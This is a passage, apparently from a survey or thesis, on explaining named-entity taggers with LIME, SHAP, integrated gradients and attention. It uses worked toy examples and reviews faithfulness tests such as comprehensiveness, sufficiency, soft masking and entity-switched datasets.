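LIME treats the tagger as a black box. It makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing, runs the tagger on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Let $z_i$ be 1 if word $i$ is present in a copy and 0 if it is missing, and let $x_z$ be the copy itself. LIME chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(x_z)-w_0-\sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

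where $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. The score of word $i$ is $w_i$. Many versions add a penalty that keeps the number of non-zero scores small. When the tagger is the model under study, a mask has to fill each gap, because simply deleting words could delete the one whose tag needs explaining.

LIME scores can change with the random sample and the choice of $\pi$. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) also notes that, unlike SHAP values, LIME scores do not sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so it is hard to check whether they are complete.

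SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In the version for text that *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) describes, the words are the players. If $N$ is the set of all the words and $v(S)$ is the tagger's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

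The bracketed term is the change in $v$ when word $i$ is added to the words in $S$. The fraction is the share of all word orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$, so the score is the word's average contribution over all orders. The scores sum to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$. A sentence of 20 words has over a million subsets, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample.

The Shapley formula doesn't define what it means for a word to be absent, and Sarpong and Commey consider that definition to be often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. A program can replace the word with a fixed symbol, draw replacements without regard to the rest of the sentence, or average over words that fit the rest of the sentence. The choice can greatly change how much credit a context cue gets. In "The CEO of ___ resigned", the words that fit are mostly company names,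 so the tagger will still predict an organisation when "Acme" is absent. The context then gets credit for the tag, even if the tagger ignores the context and recognises each company by name. With a fixed mask in the gap, the context would get no credit for this tagger's prediction.

Attribution methods often produce different rankings for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations.

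### When the name and the context are each nearly enough

Suppose a tagger labels "Nicholas Romanov" as a person in "Nicholas Romanov abdicated the throne in 1917". The following probabilities of a person tag are made up for illustration:

| | Context visible | Context masked |
|---|---|---|
| Name visible | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Name masked | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Removing the context lowers the model's score by 0.03 when the name is visible and by 0.80 when the name is masked. If the name and the context are the two players, there are two possible orders, so the Shapley value of the context is the average of these drops, $(0.03+0.80)/2=0.415$. The name's value is $(0.08+0.85)/2=0.465$. The two values sum to 0.88, the difference in score between the intact sentence and the one with everything masked.

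The context adds 0.03 to the probability when the name is visible and 0.80 when it is hidden. The Shapley value is one fair way to divide the 0.88, but it doesn't predict the effect of either removal. A reader who sees the context's score of 0.415 might expect the probability to fall sharply without the context, but it would still be 0.95.

The same Shapley values can also describe a tagger that behaves very differently:

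| | Both visible | Name only | Context only | Neither | Value of context | Value of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagger A | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.415 | 0.465 |
| Tagger B | 0.98 | 0.565 | 0.515 | 0.10 | 0.415 | 0.465 |

Tagger B needs both kinds of evidence, and removing the context lowers its probability by 0.415 whether the name is visible or masked. For tagger A, the name and the context are close substitutes. The interaction between them measures this difference. It is the context's effect with the name visible minus its effect with the name masked, which is $0.03-0.80=-0.77$ for tagger A and zero for tagger B. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) found that explanations scoring interactions between spans did better than other types on most of the properties tested. With only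 two units, though, reporting all four probabilities is simplest.

LIME weights each version of the sentence by its similarity to the original, and its scores for tagger A can vary widely depending on how similarity is defined. If all four versions have equal weight, the context's score is 0.415, the same as its Shapley value. If the intact sentence has weight 1, the versions with one part masked have weight 0.5 and the fully masked version has weight 0.1, the context's score falls to 0.184 and the name's to 0.234.

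Gradients show the same split. Let $n$ and $c$ run from 0 (masked) to 1 (visible) for the name and the context. The simplest smooth function that matches tagger A's four probabilities is

$$p(n,c)=0.10+0.85n+0.80c-0.77nc$$

Its gradient with respect to $c$ is $0.80-0.77n$, or only 0.03 at the intact sentence. Integrated gradients average this gradient along the line where $n=c=\alpha$, which gives $0.80-0.385=0.415$. A real network would be less regular, but the example shows why a plain gradient can miss a cue that integrated gradients detect. A baseline that removes only the context and keeps the name would be more useful for judging whether the tagger needed the cue. With that baseline, the scores of the context words would sum to 0.03.

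The figures of 0.80 and 0.415 both depend on inputs with the name masked. Madsen and colleagues consider such inputs valid only if the model was trained on masked contexts. Ghaddar and colleagues' taggers, which were trained on sentences with masked names, come closer to meeting this condition than an ordinary fine-tuned BERT. The problem gets worse when the Shapley calculation treats every word as a separate player. The formula gives each possible number of remaining words the same total weight, so on average half of the other words are missing, and few taggers have been trained on such sentences.

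### Which output to explain

Even for a single tag on a single word, $f$ can be either a probability or the raw score that the network converts into a probability. Sarpong and Commey's survey uses the raw score for classifiers. The choice matters most when the tagger is confident. When the name is visible, removing the context lowers tagger A's probability by 0.03, less than a twentieth of the fall when the name is masked. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two falls are 0.95 and 4.39, so the smaller is more than a fifth of the larger. The smaller fall counts for more in log-odds because a drop in probability from 0.98 to 0.95 more than doubles the chance of an error.

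A CRF adds further options. The network's own score for tag $a$ on word $k$, $E_k(a)$, leaves out the influence of neighbouring tags. The marginal probability includes it by summing over every sequence that gives word $k$ that tag:

$$P(t_k=a\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{t:\,t_k=a}e^{\text{score}(t)}}{\sum_t e^{\text{score}(t)}}$$

If a cue makes I-ORG more likely on the second word of a company name, the transition scores can make B-ORG more likely on the first. An explanation of $E_k$ for the first word would miss this effect, but an explanation of the marginal would include it.

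Explaining the probability of the whole tag sequence mixes the evidence for every name in the sentence. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "heads for" might get a high score because it supports the location tag on "Baghdad", and a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about "Ekeus". A better target for a multi-word name is the joint probability of the tags on that name, summed over all possible tags for the rest of the sentence. Averaging the probabilities of its words, as Lee and colleagues did, can hide a low probability for one of them. If the two words of a name have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, but the joint probability can't exceed 0.5.

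The explanation also depends on the alternative. Agarwal and colleagues use "Washington" as an example of a name that can be a person, a location or an organisation. In "Washington beat Dallas", it refers to a team, which CoNLL-2003 would label as an organisation. Suppose integrated gradients give these made-up scores:

| | Organisation | Location | Organisation minus location |
|---|---|---|---|
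| "Washington" | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| "beat" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Dallas" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

"Washington" is the most important word for the organisation score alone, but when the target is organisation rather than location, it counts against the tag and "beat" explains it. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, a word's score for this contrast is its score for organisation minus its score for location, so the contrast needs no extra computation if both use the same baseline.

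Explaining why the tagger chose organisation rather than O would be different again, because it concerns whether the tagger found a name. Context cues mostly concern a name's type, so comparing two types usually suits them better than scoring one tag.

Generative language models raise the same problem in another form. Pramanik and colleagues note that such a model needs a separate attribution for every token it produces. If a tagger writes a list of names under each type, the target could be the log-probability of writing "Washington" under organisations minus that of writing it under locations. Attributing the name's token under only one heading would mostly explain why the model copied the word from the sentence.

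### From word pieces to phrases

BERT-type taggers usually read a word's tag from its first piece. *DeformAR* (Younes, 2026) examines an Arabic tagger in which the later pieces have no labels of their own but still influence the first piece's vector. Keeping only each word's first piece reduced the number of distinct entity words in the training data from 4,069 to 3,445, because some words share a first piece. The tagger has to use the later pieces or the context to tell these words apart. An explanation that reports only the first piece's score can therefore leave out evidence from the name itself.

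Integrated gradients and Shapley values are meant to divide a total among the inputs, and adding up the scores of a word's pieces preserves that total, while averaging them does not. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score sentences, so that long sentences don't score highly just because of their length. But averaging can give a short cue a low score even when it contains an important word. If "CEO" scores 0.30 and the other two words of "the CEO of" score zero, the phrase gets 0.30 as a sum and 0.10 as an average.

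Shapley results also depend on whether words are grouped before or after the calculation. Suppose a name and two context words can each raise the output from 0 to 1 alone. As three separate players, they get a third of the credit each, so the context gets two thirds. If the two context words form a single player, the context gets only half, even though the tagger is the same. Comparisons between name evidence and context should therefore fix the units in advance, ideally with the whole name as one unit.

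*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) found that different methods systematically select different classes of words, but that these differences largely even out when phrases are compared instead. For example, one method might select "CEO" and another "of", but both point to the phrase "the CEO of". This agreement makes a phrase a better candidate for testing than a single word, although two methods can share the same mistake.

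### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer an explanation without extra computation, because a transformer already computes them to make its prediction. In each attention head, word $i$ has a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for every word $j$, and these weights sum to 1 over $j$. The head's output for word $i$ is $\sum_j\alpha_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is a vector computed from word $j$. A high weight from "Acme" to "CEO" can look like evidence that "CEO" explains the tag.

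Agarwal and colleagues tried to use attention weights to compare BERT's reliance on the word with its reliance on context. Their model had 24 layers with 16 heads each, so they had to combine many weights into one number for the word and one for its context. They tried the maximum and the mean over heads and word pieces, and the two numbers were similar in all cases. This similarity is not evidence that BERT relies equally on both, because a maximum over many heads is likely to be high for almost anything, and a mean can hide the difference between a head that attends mainly to names and one that attends mainly to context.

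A wider dispute over attention dates from 2019, when Jain and Wallace argued that one can manipulate a model's attention weights without changing its output. If very different weights lead to the same prediction, a heat map of the original weights is a doubtful explanation of it. *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) summarises the debate and puts Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other side, arguing that attention can be more interpretable than a model's other weights, though what it explains is limited and depends on the setting.

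Both positions have some merit. That other weights would have given the same output does not show that the actual weights did nothing, just as an unchanged tag does not show that the tagger ignored a cue. But a weight can be part of the computation without measuring influence. The contribution to a head's output is $\alpha_{ij}v_j$, so a high weight on a short vector may matter less than a low weight on a long one. Agarwal and colleagues' gates have the same problem. In the higher layers, the vector at "CEO" also contains information from other words, possibly including "Acme". Attention weights are best used to suggest which words to change in a test.

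Pramanik and colleagues recently tested attribution methods on language models that answer questions. They joined a story passage to a science passage containing the answer, then measured how much of each method's attribution fell on the relevant evidence and how much on the story. A negative score means the story received more weight than the evidence. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on four models, and integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41.

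Both methods appear to do badly on this test, but the test has problems. Two language models marked the relevant evidence, so a high score means agreement with their annotations, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The published numbers are also puzzling. Pramanik and colleagues report results of up to 5.10 for their own method, but these should not exceed 1, because the method assigns only non-negative scores, normalised to sum to 1.

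### Attribution in NER studies from 2025 and 2026

Younes's thesis compares an Arabic tagger with an English one using a diagnostic tool called DeformAr. It leaves out attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP because, it argues, they do not apply directly to tasks where every word has its own label. The 2026 paper likewise relies on behavioural evidence, such as the tagger's confidence and loss on each word, "rather than attribution scores". The thesis's objection seems too strong. Once someone has chosen an output to explain, such as the organisation score minus the location score for one name, the formulas for integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP apply unchanged. The difficulties are justifying that choice and running a separate calculation for each name.

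The thesis examines attention by comparing each head before and after fine-tuning. In both languages, the upper layers changed more than the lower layers, which changed little, and the changes were spread over more heads in English. Younes also inspected one sentence in each language. In the Arabic sentence, the head that changed most ended up directing most of its attention to the end-of-sentence marker, while in the English sentence, the head that changed most shifted its attention from that marker towards other words. The marker appears in every sentence, so it can't be a context cue. These comparisons illustrate how fine-tuning changed attention, but they don't measure faithfulness, which would require changing the attended words and recording what happened to the tags.

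*Explanation-Guided Medical Named Entity Recognition with Stability and Boundary Awareness* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME and SHAP on Chinese medical text, using a dataset on atopic dermatitis with 5,521 entities of 13 types. Li and colleagues made small changes to the input and measured how similar the ranking of words by importance remained. SHAP was slightly more stable than LIME, with a rank correlation of 0.90 against 0.88. It also put more of its weight on the first and last words of each entity, which Li and colleagues count in its favour.

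Neither result shows that the scores are faithful. A method that always highlighted the last character of a name would be perfectly stable and would put plenty of weight on the boundary, whatever the tagger did. Li and colleagues then combined LIME and SHAP and reported a "robustness" of 0.9924 for the combination. They calculated this by adding random noise to the attribution scores and checking that the ranking barely changed. The calculation doesn't use the tagger, so even invented scores would get a high robustness value if they were far enough apart.

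They also used explanations in training, which raised F1 by 0.01 to 0.41 points across five taggers. The published training procedure gets its explanations from attention, so these gains provide little evidence about LIME or SHAP, and most are too small to mean much without repeated runs.

Li and colleagues describe two other recent methods for NER. FRIC, by Tuan-Nguyen and Le, evaluates explanations of biomedical taggers for faithfulness, relevance, influence and competence. MLSX, by Hedhili and Tiba, combines LIME and SHAP with fixed weights for a BERT tagger and is meant to provide local accuracy and global consistency. In their description, only FRIC is meant to measure faithfulness.

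*Behind the [MASK]* (2026) made more direct checks on a related clinical task, detecting dementia from text. It applied integrated gradients to classifiers trained from several random seeds and combined the scores. It then ran deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore words in order of their scores and track the model's output. Researchers who run such a test on a tagger must first decide whether it may delete the name, because the result depends on that choice. For tagger A, deleting all of the context lowers the person probability by 0.03, while deleting the name as well lowers it by 0.88.

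## Testing an explanation by deleting words or keeping only the words it names

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defines two scores that are now among the most widely used measures of faithfulness for text models. Comprehensiveness measures how much a model's confidence falls when the words named by an explanation are deleted, which should be a lot if the model depended on them. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when only those words are kept, which should be little if they were all the model needed. Nearly all the evidence about these scores comes from tasks other than NER, in which the label belongs to a whole text and a tester can delete any word. In NER the label belongs to a name within the text, so the tester must first decide what to do with the name itself.

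### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a model gives to class $j$, the class it predicts for the full text $x$. If $r$ is the set of words that the explanation names and $x\setminus r$ is the text without them, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.40 without the highlighted words and 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero.

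Attribution methods score every word instead of naming a few. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove, or keep only, the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and average the results. These percentages work for film reviews of several hundred words, but the texts in e-SNLI, one of their seven datasets, average only 16 words, so 5% is less than one word. For a tagger, removing one whole word or phrase at a time makes more sense.

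### Keeping, masking or replacing the name

In tagging, the natural counterpart of $m(x)_j$ is $f(x)$, the joint probability of the predicted tags on one name. The name's position has to survive the deletion, or there is nothing left to tag. The tester can keep the name, mask it, or replace it with a neutral string, meaning an invented word with no obvious type. If $x^a$ is the sentence after choice $a$, the scores of a context cue $c$ are

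$$\text{comp}_a(c)=f(x^a)-f(x^a\setminus c),\qquad \text{suff}_a(c)=f(x^a)-f(x^a_c)$$

where $x^a_c$ keeps only the cue and whatever stands in the name's place. Both scores start from $x^a$, so the loss of the name doesn't count as an effect of the cue.

Take the cue "the CEO of" in "The CEO of Acme resigned on Monday". These organisation probabilities are made up:

| In the name's place | Whole context | Cue removed | Cue only | No context | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
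|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acme" | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A mask | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| "Vorn" | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

With "Acme" in place, the tagger hardly needed the cue. With the name masked, the cue looks decisive.

An explanation of this tag is about the sentence as it stands, so the tester should keep the name when measuring comprehensiveness. The score can be low even when the cue contributes, if the name and the cue are close substitutes. Sufficiency is almost useless with the name kept, because an explanation that names no words at all scores 0.04 in the first row, and the cue's 0.01 is only slightly better. With the name masked, the empty explanation scores 0.78 and the cue 0.08, which is a meaningful difference.

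A neutral string such as "Vorn" falls between the other two options because it still has a capital letter and looks like a word. No string is neutral for every entity type, since an invented word may resemble a drug in a biomedical abstract and a surname in a news story. Averaging over several strings would help. Masks aren't neutral either. Two in a row may suggest a first name and a surname, and Agarwal and colleagues' BERT often labeled a meaningless symbol as a name.

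Masking the cue is also safer than deleting it. Deleting "The CEO of" makes "Acme" the first word of the sentence, where a capital letter is no longer evidence of a name.

The "no context" column can also be used to normalise the scores. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, noticed that a classifier of personal attacks predicted "no attack" even for an empty input, so an explanation with no words in it looked almost perfectly sufficient. They correct for this by comparing each score with the effect of removing the entire text. For a context cue, the equivalent is the effect of removing all the context. The cue accounts for 0.03 of a possible 0.04 when the name is visible and 0.58 of a possible 0.78 when a mask replaces it, or about three quarters in both cases. The cue is therefore the most important part of the context whether or not the name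 is masked, but the raw scores are still needed to show that the context hardly matters when "Acme" is visible.

### Random phrases of equal length

Removing any words can damage a sentence, and removing more usually does more damage, so these scores need a random control, as AutoTriggER did. DeYoung and colleagues provide one by giving words random scores and running the same test, averaged over ten runs. These are some of their results for classifiers built on BERT:

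| Source of the scores | Film reviews, comp. | Film reviews, suff. | FEVER, comp. | FEVER, suff. | e-SNLI, comp. | e-SNLI, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

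On FEVER, where the task is to check a claim against evidence, attention has a sufficiency of 0.122, the same as random scores. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the words with the most attention are less sufficient than random words. LIME beats random scores on all three datasets.

The same experiments include a clear case of an explanation that was plausible but not faithful. On reports of clinical trials, attention agreed with the evidence people had marked far better than random scores did (0.506 against 0.014 on a measure of ranking). But attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as for random scores. The classifier performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.43, so it may not have depended on any evidence enough for the test to detect.

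To test a context cue, the tester should compare it with unbroken phrases of the same number of words that overlap neither the cue nor the name. These phrases should also be about as close to the name, because nearby words may affect the prediction more, regardless of their meaning. Short sentences contain few such phrases. In "The CEO of Acme resigned on Monday", the only one to compare with "The CEO of" is "resigned on Monday". If removing it lowered the organisation probability by 0.04, the cue's 0.03 would not stand out, but one comparison is weak evidence. A fair test needs many sentences and should report both how often the cue has a larger effect than a random phrase and the average difference.

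### Single words and whole phrases

Explanations that name the same number of words can name one phrase or several scattered words, and which scores better tends to depend on whether the test deletes those words or keeps only them. Sun and colleagues compared explanations that named single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases on SNLI and FEVER, where each input consists of two texts and each pair takes one item from each text. They produced all three types with Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients for BERT and BART, which gave 12 comparisons across the two datasets. They removed or kept the same number of words for every type, and counted how often the predicted label changed instead of measuring the change in its probability.

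Single words had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of the 12 comparisons and word pairs in the other 5. Phrase pairs did better on sufficiency, where they were best in 7 comparisons and single words in only 3. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the extra words in a phrase, which contribute little to the prediction but make the remaining text more coherent. On FEVER, word pairs and phrase pairs often scored no better than random words on sufficiency, so their advantage over single words there is weak evidence that they are better explanations.

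The same thing could easily happen in NER. If the test removes three words, a method that scores single words might choose "CEO", "shareholders" and "profits", removing three separate cues. A method that scores phrases might choose "the CEO of", which contains one strong cue and two function words. Removing the scattered words would probably cause the larger fall, but "the CEO of" would make more sense on its own. This is an extrapolation, since Sun and colleagues didn't test a tagger, and NER doesn't involve connecting two texts.

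Phrase pairs also agreed more closely with human annotations than single words did, and they were the most useful type for helping a second model predict the first one's outputs in 9 of 12 comparisons. Comprehensiveness therefore tended to be higher for explanations that people would find less natural.

### What a sufficiency score depends on

A low sufficiency score is supposed to mean that the named words are informative. Kamp and colleagues tested this on rationales, the words that people had marked as reasons for a label. Their six datasets, which make 14 tasks with variants, cover argument detection, film-review sentiment, hate speech, inference between sentences, grammatical phrases and named entities. They fine-tuned four models of 110 to 160 million parameters (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) three times on each task.

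The NER data is CoNLL-2003, recast as four yes-or-no tasks. In each task, the model decides whether a sentence contains one of the four entity types, such as a person. The entity words serve as the rationale and make up 7% of the text on average. Sufficiency here measures what happens when the model sees only the names without their context, which is the reverse of testing a context cue.

Kamp and colleagues expected that rationales with good sufficiency would also help in training. To find out, they added a loss that pushed the attention in a model's last layer towards the rationale. For the NER tasks, the table gives F1 without this loss and, in brackets, the factor by which the loss changed it:

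| Does the sentence contain ...? | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 0.967 (1.01) | 0.924 (1.01) | 0.722 (1.01) | 0.755 (1.00) |
| an organisation | 0.911 (0.99) | 0.860 (1.01) | 0.766 (1.00) | 0.652 (1.00) |
| a location | 0.935 (1.00) | 0.900 (1.00) | 0.734 (1.02) | 0.723 (1.03) |
| a miscellaneous entity | 0.844 (1.00) | 0.817 (1.03) | 0.702 (0.98) | 0.539 (1.03) |

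Directing attention to the names made almost no difference. In 12 of the 16 cases, the confidence interval includes no change, and each interval comes from only three runs. Gains were larger on some other tasks, such as 14% for BERT on arguments about unfamiliar topics.

They also trained the models to pick out the rationale words. On the NER tasks, three of the models beat a baseline that marks no words by 1% to 14%. BERT scored below that baseline, at 0.90 times its score for organisations and 0.94 times for locations. This is strange because BERT tags names so well in the same corpus, and it makes the measure hard to trust.

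Sufficiency did not predict either result. Across the six datasets, its strongest correlation with the benefit of attention training was −0.49, for BERT, which is far from significant with so few datasets ($p=0.33$). For individual texts, the pattern was contrary to expectation. On arguments about unfamiliar topics, BERT trained with rationales was right on 95% of the texts in the top tenth by sufficiency score, where the rationale alone fell furthest short of the full text, but on only 33% of those in the bottom tenth.

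Kamp and colleagues conclude that the sufficiency score measures the effect of the remaining context, and they rename it "contextual impact". Suppose "superb" is the rationale for two reviews, and the model assigns a 0.60 probability of being positive when it sees only that word. The first review contains more praise and gets 0.95 in full, while the second contains complaints and gets 0.40. Sufficiency is 0.35 for the first and −0.20 for the second, although the rationale and the model's response to it are identical.

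The link with accuracy is partly arithmetic, however, because Kamp and colleagues measure the probability of the correct label. With two labels, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, in which case the prediction is right. It can fall below −0.5 only if the prediction is wrong. They observe exactly these two thresholds in the argument data. The accuracy figures are therefore weaker evidence about how models use context than they seem, but the example of the two reviews doesn't depend on them.

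The length of an explanation also affects its score. In the hate-speech data, the set of words that at least one annotator marked got a lower sufficiency score than the set that every annotator marked, for all four models. The disputed words may be informative, as Kamp and colleagues suggest, but the larger set also keeps more of the text.

The comparisons of individual texts did not include the NER tasks, and those tasks label whole sentences, not individual words. A model could predict that a sentence contains a person because of "abdicated", without identifying which word is the name. Studies of context cues should report the probabilities themselves, because "The CEO of" with a masked name might give 0.80 in two sentences and still get different sufficiency scores if the other words differ.

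### Sentences unlike any in training

Masking a cue can also lower the probability just because the sentence no longer resembles the tagger's training data. This problem is usually worse for the sufficiency test because it removes most of the sentence.

Masking random phrases of equal length is a partial control because it puts the same number of masks into the sentence. It doesn't help if removing the cue also breaks the grammar and removing the random phrase doesn't. Kamp and colleagues found that deleting and masking the context gave similar average scores across datasets, with a correlation of 0.94 for BERT. This agreement isn't enough to validate the scores, because both methods produce odd sentences and could share the same error.

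One way to address the unfamiliarity of reduced text is to train a new model on it. Carton and colleagues did this with RoBERTa and human rationales on six datasets, none of them for NER. They compared a model trained on full texts with one trained only on rationales, testing both on rationales. The model trained on rationales was more accurate on four of the six datasets, and on three of those four it also beat a model trained and tested on full texts. So a standard model can do poorly on reduced text partly because such text is unfamiliar, even when the remaining words contain enough information.

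The probabilities gave little indication of the effect on accuracy. The MultiRC and SST datasets had nearly the same sufficiency, but when the standard model saw only the rationales, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

Retraining creates its own problems. The choice of words to keep can reveal the label. For "neutral" pairs in e-SNLI, annotators could mark words only in the second sentence, so removing the unmarked words leaves the first sentence empty. A retrained model can learn that an empty first sentence means "neutral". Carton and colleagues think that uneven rationales contributed to their unusual results on this dataset. In NER, a tagger retrained on cues could similarly learn from their position, since titles come before person names. More fundamentally, the retrained model's accuracy doesn't show which words the original model used.

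### Removing words in part

Soft masking alters the text more gently. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. If the attribution method gives word $i$ a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1, the altered vector is

$$x'_i=x_i\odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Each number in the vector is kept with probability $q_i$, which is $a_i$ in the sufficiency test and $1-a_i$ in the comprehensiveness test. The most important words therefore lose the fewest numbers in the sufficiency test and the most in the comprehensiveness test.

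They judged the scores by how often each ranked a real attribution above a random one, on four classification datasets with five attribution methods. Soft masking raised this share from 39.4% to 52.9% for comprehensiveness and from 34.9% to 46.2% for sufficiency. These are clear improvements, but three of the four figures are below the 50% that a coin toss would get, perhaps partly because ties count as failures. The test also assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones, which is what a faithfulness score is supposed to establish.

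Zhao and Aletras leave sequence labelling, which includes NER, to future work. Their method also offers little for a single context cue, because if the cue's words score 1 and all other words score 0, each vector is either kept whole or removed, as in ordinary masking.

Soft masking is also biased because methods that give words higher scores on average keep more of the text, as Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They tested a version that drops whole word vectors at random, using film reviews and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while the gradient methods kept 18 to 21. On soft sufficiency, where higher is better in their version, random scores got 0.132 and no gradient method they compared got more than 0.089. Only their new attribution method, which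 kept 62 words, did better than random, at 0.138.

Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average reaches a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $s_i$ is the score of word $i$ and $m$ is the number of words. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81 and 0.01. For $\pi=0.5$, the first method needs $\alpha=1$ and the second needs $\alpha=0.5$, which turns its scores into 0.9 and 0.1 as well. The two explanations now get the same result, as they should if they differ only in scale.

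With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency for both language models tested, but on comprehensiveness they still equalled or beat three of the eight attribution methods for each model. Most methods did better than random only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan are unsure whether this is because their tasks (sentiment, question answering and text generation) need a lot of context or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that the altered vectors may still differ from those of natural text, so the correction makes comparisons fairer but doesn't solve the off-distribution problem.

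### Training the model on masked text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on masked text before the test, which Madsen and colleagues do in pretraining. For each training text, they choose a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1, mask each token with probability $t$, and train the model to restore the missing tokens. The model therefore learns from texts with few masks as well as texts that are nearly all masks. They then measure each token's importance by occlusion, using the output's raw score.

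Steerling-8B, which was trained this way, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It also has other interpretability features, so this comparison doesn't show how much training with masks alone hurts performance. Steerling-8B is also a general language model, so its results don't show how well the approach would work for a tagger.

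A tagger could get the same benefit from fine-tuning on sentences with random words masked and the correct tags kept. The fine-tuning matters because pretraining with masks teaches a model only to restore words.

Even a familiar mask marks a word as unknown rather than absent, and a model trained to fill gaps may guess the word. In "The ___ of Acme resigned on Monday", the missing word is probably "CEO", "head" or "chairman". If the tagger infers this, masking "CEO" will hardly change the tag's probability, even if the tagger used the word in the original sentence.

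Training with masks may also change what the tagger relies on. Masking names made Ghaddar and colleagues' BERT rely more on context, so masking context words might teach a tagger to rely on the name alone. The test is therefore valid for the tagger trained with masks, and its results apply in practice only if people use that tagger.

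## Testing an explanation by swapping names and contexts or planting known cues

A tester can replace words instead of masking them, so that the sentence still reads like ordinary text. If a tagger depends on "the CEO of", another company's name after those words should usually get the same tag. The tag on the original name should also become less certain when a less informative phrase replaces the cue.

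### Changing the name and keeping the context

Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, replaced the names in the CoNLL-2003 test set and left the rest of the text alone. In their main experiment, they put one name in place of every person in the test set, scored the taggers, and repeated this with 20 typical names from each of the 15 most populous countries. These are some of the average F1 scores for persons, computed word by word:

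| Names in the test set | BiLSTM-CRF, words only | BiLSTM-CRF, words and letters | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| Common American | 98.2 | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Indian | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Ethiopian | 96.6 | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| Indonesian | 88.7 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Vietnamese | 84.2 | 84.5 | 89.8 |

Common American names raised BERT's recall to 99.7%. It found these names in almost every context, including those that give little clue to the entity type, so context cues are unlikely to be the main reason for those tags. Performance was very poor on some other names. For example, the words-only BiLSTM had an F1 of 37.9 on "My On", a Vietnamese name made of two English words.

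They also replaced persons, locations and organisations together. To avoid sentences like "We withdrew money from the Mayo Clinic", they replaced banks with banks and newspapers with newspapers. With Vietnamese names, F1 over all entity types fell from 91.2 to 73.6 for the words-only BiLSTM and from 94.4 to 88.2 for BERT.

One sentence in the test set mentions "the Italian newspaper Gazzetta dello Sport", which the BiLSTM tagged correctly. When "Hari Bhoomi" or "Tien Phong" replaced "Gazzetta dello Sport", the BiLSTM tagged the newspaper as a person. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such systems probably ignore predictive contexts. The errors show that the word "newspaper" isn't sufficient for this tagger to predict an organisation, which weakens any explanation that cites the word alone. But the word may still have raised the organisation score, just not enough to outweigh a name that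 looks like a person's.

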